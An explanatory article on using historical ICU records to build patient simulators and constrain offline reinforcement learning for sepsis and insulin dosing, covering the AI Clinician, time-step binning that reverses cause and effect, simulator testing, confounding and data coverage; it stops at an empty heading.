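# Using historical patient data to constrain exploration in reinforcement learning for healthcare

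## Why a treatment-learning program cannot experiment on patients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score higher. Medical researchers have applied it to drug dosing in intensive care, mechanical ventilation, chemotherapy and insulin delivery. They rarely let the program practise on patients, and instead train it on the records of past patients. One way is to build a patient simulator, a model that predicts how a patient's condition will change after a given treatment, and let the program practise inside it. Records cover some treatments well and others hardly at all, so researchers also penalise or forbid choices that the records do not support.

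### Sepsis as a series of decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which presents a simulated intensive-care unit for testing learning programs, links sepsis to about one in five deaths worldwide. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Excess fluid, however, builds up in the tissues and can injure organs, and an abrupt change in vasopressor dose can disturb the heart's rhythm.

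Doctors have no single agreed standard for dosing sepsis treatments, as Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) noted in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. This is still largely true. The 2026 international guidelines keep norepinephrine as the first-choice vasopressor but move towards adjusting treatment to the individual patient (ICU Management & Practice, 2026). The guideline panel found too little evidence to make a recommendation on some questions, according to the University of Michigan's *Surviving sepsis*.

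Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, use sepsis to show how to turn a clinical problem into one that a program can learn. The *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment for the next few hours, in this case a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows. Gottesman and colleagues set it to zero at every step except the last, where it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. A *transition* is one recorded step, consisting of a state, the treatment given, the next state and the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the treatment to choose in each state or, more generally, the probability π(a|s) of choosing treatment a in state s.

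The rewards of a whole hospital stay add up to the *return*. Most researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the average runs over all the stays that could unfold under policy π. This is less abstract than it looks. Choudhary and colleagues set the reward to 1 for survival and 0 for death and do without discounting (γ = 1), which makes J(π) simply the share of patients who survive under the policy.

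A *Markov decision process* represents the patient's response to treatment by combining the states, actions and rewards with transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ at the next step. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write the process as a list, (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ), in which d₀ describes the states in which patients arrive. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and treatment. This assumption is hard to meet with patients, because one whose blood pressure has been low for two days and one whose pressure has just dropped may look the same on a chart. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that researchers can in principle satisfy the assumption by including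 more of the history in the state.

### Why free exploration is ruled out

Nobody knows the transition probabilities for septic patients, so a learning program cannot calculate the best policy directly and needs experience instead. Some of that experience has to come from trying actions that do not yet look best, to find out what they do. This is called *exploration*. A common method is to pick an action at random some of the time and the apparent best one otherwise.

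Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how much of this a program needs. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return after giving treatment a in state s and choosing the best treatments from then on. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over the treatments a′ available in the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. According to Riachi and colleagues, the learner must visit every combination of state and treatment infinitely often for the table to reach the right values. In practice a finite number of visits is enough, but that number is very large. Five common algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues ran in their simulator needed between about 105,000 and 387,000 simulated stays before their results levelled off, and the quickest of the five performed barely better than random choice.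 The hospital data behind the simulator come from about 17,000 sepsis patients.

Trying every combination of patient condition and treatment would include terrible choices, such as giving no vasopressor to a patient in deep shock or the highest dose to a patient who needs none. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call the risks of such exploration unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Levine and colleagues remark that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained policy, and that using a half-trained one on patients is out of the question. Doctors have a duty to give each patient the best available treatment, but exploration often means giving one that is probably worse because the result will be informative. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022)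 adds that exploration may also be unfair, because some groups of patients may bear more of the bad results than others.

### Two meanings of exploration

Medicine does experiment on patients, in randomised controlled trials. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these trials as an "explore-then-commit" strategy, in which researchers assign treatments at random for a fixed number of patients and then adopt whichever did best. The ethical justification is clinical equipoise, an idea Benjamin Freedman introduced in 1987. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) quotes his test, "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about which treatment is better. If experts disagree in this way, random assignment does not knowingly put anyone at a disadvantage. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) gives a second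 condition, that the design of the trial should be able to resolve the disagreement.

A trial that randomised septic patients between an earlier and a later start of a vasopressor could meet both conditions if experts dispute the timing, but a trial that assigned random doses across the whole range could not. The risk of the treatment also matters. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that researchers can rapidly randomise a health app's messages, but that doing the same with a high-risk treatment would be unethical.

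Exploration can therefore mean two different activities. Inside a simulator, a program can explore as widely as its designers allow, even trying lethal doses, because no patient can be harmed. The danger arises later, if the simulator was wrong and somebody uses the resulting policy to treat patients. With real patients, exploration can only mean limited randomisation, in which clinicians first decide which treatments are acceptable for the patient and one of those is then chosen at random. Historical records are relevant to both activities because they can show which treatments clinicians have considered acceptable, but most of the technical work concerns exploration inside the simulator.

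### The AI Clinician

The simulator is usually built from old records. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, with no new trials. The *behaviour policy* is the way clinicians chose treatments in those records, and researchers can estimate it by counting. If 40 of 100 patients in some state received a certain dose, the estimated probability of that dose is 0.4. The aim is to find a policy that does better than the clinicians did.

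The best-known medical attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used MIMIC-III, the third version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, an anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Researchers anywhere can apply to use it after a course in data protection, which partly explains why so much of the field relies on data from one hospital. Frost and colleagues use the newer version, MIMIC-IV. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a steroid study, uses both MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database covering many American hospitals.

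Komorowski and colleagues divided each of 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours. Each step held 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatments. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patient conditions, and each group became one state. The researchers divided fluid doses into five levels, one for no fluid and one for each quartile of the doses that doctors had given. They did the same for vasopressors, which made 25 possible actions. The reward at the end of the record was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted nearly as much as an early one.

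The transition probabilities came from counting. If patients in state s received treatment a 50 times and 10 of them were in state s′ four hours later, T(s′|s, a) is 0.2. With the table complete, the computer could solve the problem by policy iteration, without trying treatments on patients. It started from a random policy, calculated that policy's value in every state, switched each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing.

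The resulting policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had. In a second set of 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the program would have recommended them 30% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of their policy at 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, against 56.9 for the clinicians. But Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, judged the available methods for making such estimates unreliable for sepsis. Researchers have kept the formulation anyway. Frost and colleagues describe 4-hour steps as standard practice in sepsis research, though their own tests gave evidence against using them.

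### The pull of rarely tried treatments

A hospital record shows what happened after the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened after twice the dose, or none. Levine and colleagues call these "what if" questions counterfactual queries. Offline learning cannot avoid them, because a policy that only repeats what the clinicians did will not improve on them. The outcomes of similar patients who received the other dose provide a rough answer, setting aside confounding (the possibility that an unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of dose and the outcome). If there are hardly any such patients, the answer is close to a guess.

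Many combinations of patient state and treatment have few records. The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 treatments, which make 18,750 combinations. Choudhary and colleagues, working from almost the same data, count about 13 steps per stay, so the 17,083 admissions yield roughly 227,000 recorded decisions, or about 12 per combination if they were spread evenly. But doctors treat patients in similar condition in similar ways, so a few treatments account for most of the records in a state and the others have almost none.

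Thin data is a particular problem for a learner that maximises predicted outcome, because it picks the highest estimate, and the highest estimates tend to be those based on few patients, where chance has the largest effect. Suppose that in some state 400 patients received the usual dose and 70% survived. Ten other doses were given to three patients each, and all ten are in truth worse, with a survival rate of 60%. The chance that all three patients on one of these doses survive is 0.6³, or about 22%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 91%. When it does, the program will recommend that dose over the usual one, which is better.

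Ordinary trial and error corrects this kind of mistake because the program tries the overrated dose, patients do badly, and the estimate comes down. Offline, the program gets no new results, so the error stays in the table and spreads through the Q-learning formula to every state that leads there. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Scott Fujimoto and others that found algorithms overrate unseen combinations even when all the training data come from an optimal policy.

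Gottesman and colleagues saw a clinical version of this when they trained a standard algorithm on sepsis records. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment scores poorly in the data. The records contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so few deaths lower the score for doing nothing. Any intensive-care doctor would spot this error at once, but a slightly wrong dose for a moderately ill patient would be much harder to notice.

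Komorowski and colleagues had foreseen some of this and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the program would choose among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Choudhary and colleagues later tested how much protection a cut-off of five gives by building two versions of their simulator that differed only in the cut-off and calculating the best possible policy in each.

| | Survival | Average stay (4-hour steps) |
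|---|---|---|
| Patients in the MIMIC-III data | 77% | 13.3 |
| Best policy, cut-off of 5 | 96% | 24.8 |
| Best policy, cut-off of 20 | 88% | 11.0 |

Better dosing of two familiar treatments could not plausibly cut deaths from 23% to 4%, and Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the program exploited rare actions that had turned out well by chance. Consistent with this, when they removed treatments at random, the results of the best policy varied more in the version with the lower cut-off, as one would expect if it relied on a few lucky entries. The 88% survival rate does not predict outcomes for real patients either, and they warn against drawing medical conclusions from their simulator. Still, changing one counting rule moved the apparent survival rate by eight percentage points.

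In a more careful version of the same idea, researchers fit a simulator to the records, work out for which states and treatments its predictions can be trusted, and keep the learner within those limits by either forbidding or penalizing everything else. Whether a prediction can be trusted depends largely on *coverage*, meaning how well the records represent a given combination of state and treatment. The crudest measure counts how often each combination appears and applies a cut-off, but this fails when the state is a list of continuous measurements that no two patients share exactly. The restriction also limits what the learner can discover. Levine and colleagues place exploration outside the scope of offline learning, so if the records hold no examples of a treatment that works better, an algorithm may have no way to discover it, and somebody would have to test it in a trial.

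## Building a patient simulator from medical records

A hospital chart is a list of timestamped events, often unevenly spaced. A nurse enters a blood pressure at 13:02, a lactate result comes back at 13:40, someone changes an infusion rate at 13:55, and then there may be no entries for three hours. A simulator learns from a much more regular table, in which every row is a transition. Researchers have to convert the chart into that table, and the choices they make in doing so affect what the simulator predicts.

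### From chart to transitions

Researchers first choose the variables that describe the patient. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses 38, of which 33 change during the stay. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 42 for SepsisAgent, a language model that consults a patient simulator before it recommends a dose. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) describes ventilated patients by only their heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen saturation, age and sex, along with the previous two hours of history. Having so few variables makes a simulated patient easier for a doctor to grasp and similar patients easier to find in the records. But this simulator cannot distinguish two patients who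 differ only in kidney function, so it predicts an average of what happened to both.

Each time step holds one value per variable, so multiple readings must be reduced to one. Wu and colleagues add up urine output and fluids, and average the heart rate and blood pressure. They keep the last laboratory result, the worst consciousness score, and the highest vasopressor rate. These rules are reasonable, but they all lose information. An average can hide a short collapse in blood pressure, and recording the highest vasopressor rate makes a ten-minute peak look like four hours at that dose.

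Many time steps have no reading for some variables, especially laboratory tests. The usual remedy is to carry the last value forward until a new one arrives. If a patient has no earlier value, Wu and colleagues fill in the median of the training patients. Chang and Kuo fill such gaps backwards from the patient's next reading, which puts a result into the state before any clinician could have seen it. Filled values also make patients look steadier than they were. Doctors tend to order a test when they are worried, so a lactate measurement is informative whatever its value. Wu and colleagues therefore also give their simulator a marker for each variable showing whether its value was measured or filled in.

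Treatments need similar work. Patients receive different vasopressors, so Wu and colleagues convert each drug into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. A dose of phenylephrine, for example, counts as a tenth of that dose of norepinephrine. They weight fluids by how far each expands the blood volume, from 0.25 for a very dilute saline to 8 for a highly concentrated one. Most sepsis researchers then sort each treatment into five levels, as Komorowski and colleagues did for the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang set the boundaries for vasopressors at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and those for fluids at 125, 250 and 500 millilitres an hour, with a separate level for none. Their top fluid level has no upper limit, so a simulator built on these levels treats two litres and six litres over four hours as the same action.

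Studies also define a good outcome differently. Sun and Tang give a reward of 100 if the patient survives to discharge or to the end of the recorded trajectory, which covers 80 hours at most. Wu and colleagues count deaths within 90 days, which included 6,646 of their 20,092 patients (33%). A patient who leaves hospital alive and dies a month later counts as a success only under Sun and Tang's definition, so policies trained on the two definitions may well differ in how aggressively they treat patients.

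### Choosing the time step

The AI Clinician's 4-hour time step has become common in sepsis research. Of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only 4-hour steps. Cutting time into equal steps, known as binning, is also common outside sepsis research. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals. Only one of the remaining seven explicitly modelled the irregular gaps between decisions.

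Averaging readings over long time steps can hide dangerous events. If a patient's glucose falls to 3 mmol/L, which is dangerously low, and a second reading in the same step is 9, the average of 6 looks healthy. Short steps avoid some of this, but they leave more missing values to fill in and require many more predictions for the same stay, each of which can be wrong.

Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same MIMIC-III patients. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length, trained policies with the same algorithm, and tested each policy on records divided at all four lengths. When they fixed their estimate of the clinicians' behaviour policy in advance, steps of 1 and 2 hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the pattern was different when the algorithm learned that estimate during training. The study gives good reason to stop treating 4 hours as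 the default, but because all of its scores are estimated from old records, it gives weaker support for any particular replacement.

### How binning reverses cause and effect

Averaging also causes a less obvious problem with the order of events. Suppose a patient is on an insulin infusion, and their glucose should stay between about 4 and 10 mmol/L.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Glucose is 7 |
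| 13:00 | Glucose is 14 |
| 13:14 | A nurse raises the insulin rate |
| 15:30 | Glucose is 8 |
| 18:00 | Glucose is 7 |

Suppose a nurse sees a high glucose reading and changes the patient's insulin dose, and the glucose comes down. A researcher later divides the day into 4-hour windows starting at 8:00, 12:00 and 16:00 and averages the glucose readings in each. The averages are 7, 11 and 7, and the insulin change falls in the middle window. The researcher still has to decide which window's data to use as the patient's state for that insulin change.

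| Source of the state | Glucose before | Treatment | Glucose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that the nurse saw | 14 | More insulin | 8 |
| Same window as the treatment | 11 | More insulin | 7 |
| Window before the treatment | 7 | More insulin | 11 |

A state taken from the same window contains information from after the decision, which no policy could have at the bedside. The glucose value of 11 is an average of 14 and 8, and the 8 is a result of the extra insulin. The problem is easy to miss because glucose still falls after the insulin.

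Tang, Yao and colleagues studied this fault in *Off by a beat*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis had it, including one of their own. In simulation experiments based on clinical data, policies trained on the misaligned records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. After they corrected the alignment, simulated mortality fell by 8–10%. They warned that testing won't reveal the fault if the test data contain it too, because a policy then gets credit for using information from the future.

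Sun and Tang correct this by shifting the treatments by one step, so that a state summarising everything up to the end of one window is paired with the treatment the patient receives in the next. This removes the information from the future. In the insulin example, however, it makes the high glucose reading that caused the treatment appear to be its result. The bottom row of the table shows this, with a patient who has normal glucose, receives more insulin and ends up with high glucose.

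Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin from MIMIC-IV. They looked for pairs in which an abnormal glucose reading led to the expected response within four hours. They found 39,342 cases of high glucose followed by a higher insulin rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 cases of low glucose followed by a lower rate or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. When they cut the records into windows of one to four hours using the shifted alignment, more than 70% of the pairs fell inside a single window and so came out reversed. The share grew as the windows got wider. This percentage covers only the pairs, not all transitions, since many insulin changes and many quiet hours belong to no such pair. But the reversed pairs are the moments when clinicians reacted to a problem, which a treatment policy most needs to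 learn from.

To test whether any of this harms the resulting policies, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, with 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. A moderately skilled program stood in for the clinician and changed the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours, which generated 10 million recorded steps. They then trained three offline algorithms on the records with their original timing, on a version that treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, and on versions binned at 2 and 4 hours. They repeated each training run 50 times.

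Every policy trained on 4-hour bins did worse than the program that had produced the records, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. But the returns estimated from the binned records were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. The 10-minute bins split an infusion that the clinician had left alone for two hours into twelve separate decisions, so policies were trained as if they could correct the dose every 10 minutes.

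Decisions in the trial came at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and Frost and colleagues note that their simplified patients may exaggerate the harm. They also trained policies on the records without first fitting a patient simulator. But a simulator fitted to the same reversed rows would learn that insulin raises glucose, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

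Neither alignment works well when a window is much longer than the time clinicians take to react. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real times, using what mathematicians call a semi-Markov decision process. The state is then the patient's condition at the moment of a decision, and the simulator has to learn

T(s′, Δt | s, a),

the joint probability of the next state and of the time Δt until the next decision. Rewards shrink with the time that has passed, by γ^Δt, and not by a fixed amount per decision. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* sets out how to adapt most offline algorithms that learn treatment values to this form. For the invented patient it recovers the correct row, from 14 to 8. The price is a harder prediction problem, because the simulator must also predict when somebody will next adjust the treatment.

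### Ways of predicting the next state

Once the table of transitions exists, the researcher can fit the simulator. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides simulators into those that learn from data, those that follow known mechanisms and those that combine the two.

**Counting.** The AI Clinician's method is the simplest that learns from data. With C for the number of times that a combination appears in the records, its formula is

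T(s′|s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a).

To simulate a patient, the computer draws the next state using these probabilities, applies the next treatment, and draws again. Anyone can check a probability against the records.

The formula doesn't show how uncertain an estimate is when the counts are small. It gives 0.2 for both 10 patients out of 50 and one patient out of five, but the standard error is about 0.06 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. With only five patients, the true probability could easily be close to zero or above a half. If nobody in state s ever received treatment a, the formula divides zero by zero. Adding a small number to every count can fix this and ensures that no transition is treated as impossible. With 750 possible next states, the number has to be very small. Adding 1 to each count would turn 10 out of 50 into 11 out of 800 and cut the estimate from 0.2 to 0.014.

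Using fewer states gives larger counts, but each state then mixes more kinds of patient. Chang and Kuo criticize an earlier simulator, which had only 50 states, for this mixing. They add that states made by a clustering algorithm often have no clear clinical meaning.

Chang and Kuo's own simulator uses nearest neighbours instead of fixed groups of patients. It draws on hourly records of ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV, and each treatment is a combination of the oxygen concentration and breathing rate set on the ventilator. To predict the next hour, it finds the 100 recorded observations most similar to the simulated patient's current one and keeps those in which clinicians chose the settings being tested. It then applies the changes that followed in those patients to the simulated patient. If none of the 100 has matching settings, the simulator labels the choice anomalous and ends the run.

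A doctor who doubts a prediction can look up the past cases behind it, which is difficult with a neural network. But those cases may not closely match the patient. Chang and Kuo estimate that their few variables, over three hours, allow about 5 × 10¹³ different observations, and they had 368,169 pairs of observation and treatment to learn from. Most of the possible observations would never occur in a living patient, but the 100 most similar cases may still not be very similar. They accept that their rule will sometimes reject a treatment that is rare but valid.

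A recurrent neural network processes a patient's stay one step at a time and updates a running summary with each new state and treatment. A transformer processes all the earlier steps together and learns which ones matter for the prediction. Both can use continuous measurements directly and take account of history, so they can distinguish two days of low blood pressure from a sudden drop.

The simulator behind SepsisAgent is a fairly small recurrent network, with an encoder that follows an earlier system called medDreamer. Wu and colleagues fitted it on 4-hour steps from the 20,092 MIMIC-IV stays, keeping part of the data back for tuning and testing. For each variable it predicts a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, the network adjusts its predictions to make

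ln σ + (s′ − μ)² / 2σ²

as small as possible on average, where s′ is the value that came next in the records. A narrow spread lowers the first term but makes the second much larger when the prediction misses, so the network does best by being confident only where it is usually right. A separate part of the network reads a 48-hour stretch of the stay and predicts the chance of death within 90 days.

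SepsisAgent proposes several doses, gets a predicted next state for each from the simulator, and then chooses one. Each prediction is only the mean of the possible next states. If half of similar patients recover and half collapse, the mean describes an intermediate state that may not occur in any patient.

Wu and colleagues also tried other networks for the simulator. A transformer predicted the next state best, with an average error of 0.292 against 0.316 for the small recurrent network. When they trained SepsisAgent inside the transformer simulator, its score rose on two of three retrospective estimates and fell on the third. They kept the simpler recurrent network. Better prediction seems to have helped somewhat, but less reliably than one might expect.

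Neural networks always return a prediction, which is both an advantage and a danger. If no patient in the records received a treatment, a counting table's formula breaks down, but a network still predicts a plausible blood pressure, based on whatever pattern it found in other patients and other doses.

**Physiological equations.** For some conditions researchers know enough of the mechanism to write it down. A well-known small example is the minimal model of glucose control that Richard Bergman and colleagues published in 1979:

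dG/dt = −(p₁ + X)G + p₁G_b

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − I_b)

G is the glucose level, I is the insulin level in the blood, and G_b and I_b are their resting values. X is the effect of insulin on the tissues, which builds up and fades with a delay. In the first equation, glucose drifts back towards its resting value at a rate p₁, and falls faster when X is high. The three parameters differ from person to person. A researcher fits them by finding the values that best reproduce one patient's readings, then predicts the next state by running the equations forward in small time steps.

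The UVA/Padova simulator that Frost and colleagues used is a much larger model of the same kind. Each virtual patient has its own values for traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts tests on it in place of animal studies before human trials of insulin-delivery programs.

Equations are attractive mainly because of how they behave outside the data. As long as p₃ is positive, more insulin lowers glucose, even at a dose that never appears in the records and even if binning has scrambled the records. However, any mechanism the equations leave out will be missing from every simulated patient, and a few scattered readings may not be enough to determine the parameters. Sepsis researchers also lack equally well-tested equations linking a dose of fluid to survival, which is a large part of why they use records. A hybrid model might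 use equations for the parts of the body that physiologists understand and a network for the rest.

### Testing the predictions

The most common test measures one-step error. Researchers give the simulator a recorded state and treatment from a patient whose records it has not seen, then compare its prediction with what happened next. Patients often change slowly, so the error means little without a baseline. Chang and Kuo use a model that always predicts no change. When gaps in laboratory results are filled with the previous value, this baseline is exactly right on every filled value, so a low average error may only show that the simulator has learned to copy the previous value.

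A policy in training runs the simulator for many steps, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose a simulator adds a fresh error of δ at every step and multiplies whatever error it already had by L. The error then follows

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + δ.

Suppose a simulation runs for 12 steps of 4 hours, and each step adds an error δ of 1 mmHg of blood pressure. If the simulated body tends to correct disturbances, with L at 0.8, the total error stays below 5 mmHg. If errors simply add up, with L at 1, it reaches 12 mmHg. If the patient is unstable and small differences grow, with L at 1.2, it reaches about 40 mmHg, which can be the difference between shock and an ordinary blood pressure. Very sick patients are more likely to be unstable, so long simulations may be least reliable where the decisions matter most. In practice, δ also tends to grow as simulated patients drift away from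 anything in the records. Liu and colleagues want simulators to represent this growing uncertainty explicitly.

To measure how prediction errors build up, a researcher can start the simulator from a real patient's first state, enter the treatments that the patient received, and let it run on its own predictions. The gap between the simulated and the real patient after 4, 8, 12 and more hours shows how far ahead the simulator's predictions can be trusted. The one-step error cannot show this, because it is the same in all three cases above.

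*Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match how often outcomes occur. Of all patients to whom the simulator gives a 20% chance of death, about 20% should die, and 90% of later blood pressures should fall inside its 90% ranges. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. SepsisAgent's simulator scores 0.804 for deaths within 90 days, while random guessing would score 0.5. But halving every predicted risk would leave this score unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. Training a policy to maximise survival requires accurate probabilities, because it involves weighing a small benefit now against a small risk later.

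Researchers can also ask whether whole simulated stays look like real ones. Chang and Kuo use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which rests on a measure k of how similar two stays are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

The x are real stays and the y are simulated ones. If simulated stays resemble real ones as much as real ones resemble each other, the terms cancel and the result is zero. Over 20 steps, the simulator scored 0.228, compared with 0.236 for Health Gym and 0.688 for ehrMGAN, two earlier generators of artificial patient data. Although Health Gym scored nearly as well as the simulator, it produced patients whose age went up and down from one step to the next, so a good overall score does not rule out obvious errors in individual patients.

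### Predicting the effect of a different treatment

A simulator could pass all of these tests and still be useless for choosing treatments. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasting a patient's course, simulating the response to a treatment and comparing alternative treatments are separate abilities. They screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, and even that definition does not require a study to simulate treatment responses.

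The trouble is that clinicians chose the treatments in the test records. Writing π_b for their behaviour policy, the average error that a one-step test reports in state s is

Σ π_b(a|s) × error(s, a),

summed over the treatments a. Suppose that 98 of 100 patients in some state received the usual dose, for which the simulator's predicted survival is off by one percentage point. Two received a high dose, for which it is off by 50. The average error is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or about 2 points, which looks excellent. A new policy that always gives the high dose will meet the 50-point error every time. If no patient received the high dose, the test does not check that prediction at all, and two simulators could get identical scores while one has the patient recovering and the other has the patient dying.

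More records of the high dose would fix this problem, but not confounding. Suppose two equally large groups of patients look the same in the data, but doctors can see that one group is sicker. They give the sicker group the high dose, and 30% of those patients die. They give the others the low dose, and 10% die. The high dose helps, because 40% of the sicker group would have died on the low dose. A simulator trained on these records will correctly predict 30% deaths after the high dose and 10% after the low dose, and it will be just as accurate on new patients treated by the same doctors. A policy trained in the simulator will give everyone the low dose, and the simulator will predict that 10% die. In reality 25% would die, compared with 20% under the doctors.

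Testing a simulator on held-out records can also miss reversed timing. If binning makes glucose appear to rise after insulin, the held-out records contain the same error, and the simulator scores well for predicting it.

Chang and Kuo's simulator may overstate the benefit of learned policies. They measured how often each policy got the simulated patient to the point where doctors could remove the breathing tube. Among the sickest patients in their MIMIC-IV test, choosing settings at random in the proportions physicians had used succeeded 39% of the time, and the best learned policy succeeded 95% of the time, which Chang and Kuo see as a strong case for decision support. But a program that had only learned to copy the physicians reached 92%. Copying doctors should not more than double their success rate, so most of the gain probably comes from consistently making the most common choice in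 a simulator that favours consistency. The criterion for removing the tube also includes a low oxygen setting, which the policy controls. A policy can therefore get closer to success by turning the oxygen down, unless the simulated patient's saturation falls as much as a real patient's would. Chang and Kuo's test of whole trajectories does not show whether it does, because they generated those trajectories with the physicians' own mix of settings.

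Wu and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they gave three general-purpose language models access to their sepsis simulator without further training. On one retrospective estimate of policy value, GPT-4.1-mini improved from 6.13 to 7.61 and o3 from 8.32 to 8.78, but Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 8.17 to 4.05. All three also became slightly more likely to recommend a high vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on short-term improvements in the simulator. They then trained SepsisAgent to use it. After training, such overdoses made up 0.14% of SepsisAgent's recommendations, compared with 0.19% of the clinicians' decisions. The training also penalized breaking sepsis guidelines, so it is hard to tell how much the simulator contributed to this low rate.

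Testing a simulator's response to treatment directly requires evidence from outside the usual records. The simplest test is to hold a simulated patient fixed, change only the dose, and check whether the prediction moves in the direction physiology requires. Raising the vasopressor dose should raise blood pressure, and a simulator that fails this test has probably learned which patients receive the drug rather than what it does. Records from hospitals with different treatment practices provide a harder test. When Chang and Kuo compared MIMIC-IV with eICU, ventilator settings differed more than patients' vital signs did, so eICU contains some treatment choices that are rare in MIMIC-IV. Using eICU does not remove the influence of unrecorded factors, however, since doctors everywhere treat sicker patients differently.

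Randomised trials remove confounding, so researchers can use a completed trial to check the simulator. They simulate each trial patient under both treatments and compare the predicted difference in survival with the difference observed in the trial. This checks the simulator only for the treatments and patients in the trial. Trials usually compare two strategies, while a sepsis simulator has 25 possible dose combinations at every step.

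## Measuring which states and treatments the records cover

For doses and patients that no trial has tested, researchers have to check how many similar cases the records contain. The number depends on whether they compare single decisions, patients or whole hospital stays.

### From one decision to a whole course

The records cover a treatment a in state s if clinicians gave it to such patients reasonably often, so that its probability under the behaviour policy, π_b(a|s), is well above zero. They cover a state if they contain enough patients in that condition, whatever treatment those patients received. With d(s) for how common the state is, the share of records showing both together is

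d(s, a) = d(s) × π_b(a|s).

The amount of evidence about a dose in a given state depends on both how many patients were in that state and what share of them received the dose. A dose given to half the patients in a state has only two patients as evidence if four were ever in that state, while a dose given to 1% of 4,000 patients has 40.

A whole course of treatment is much harder to cover. The chance that clinicians would have made every one of its decisions is a product,

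π_b(a₀|s₀) × π_b(a₁|s₁) × … × π_b(a_T|s_T),

which shrinks with each step. Take 17,000 patients with 13 decisions each. If clinicians would have agreed with a new policy 90% of the time at every step, about 4,300 patients received the full course it recommends. At 80% agreement the number is about 930, and at 50% it is two. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, cite a sepsis study of 3,855 patients in which only a few dozen matched the learned policy.

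A patient simulator needs less coverage because it learns from single transitions. It can join one patient's first day to another's second day to simulate a course of treatment that no patient received in full. This relies on the Markov assumption. If the state omits, for example, how much fluid the patient has already had, the simulator may join two days that could never belong to the same patient, and each step will still appear well covered by the records.

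### The positivity condition

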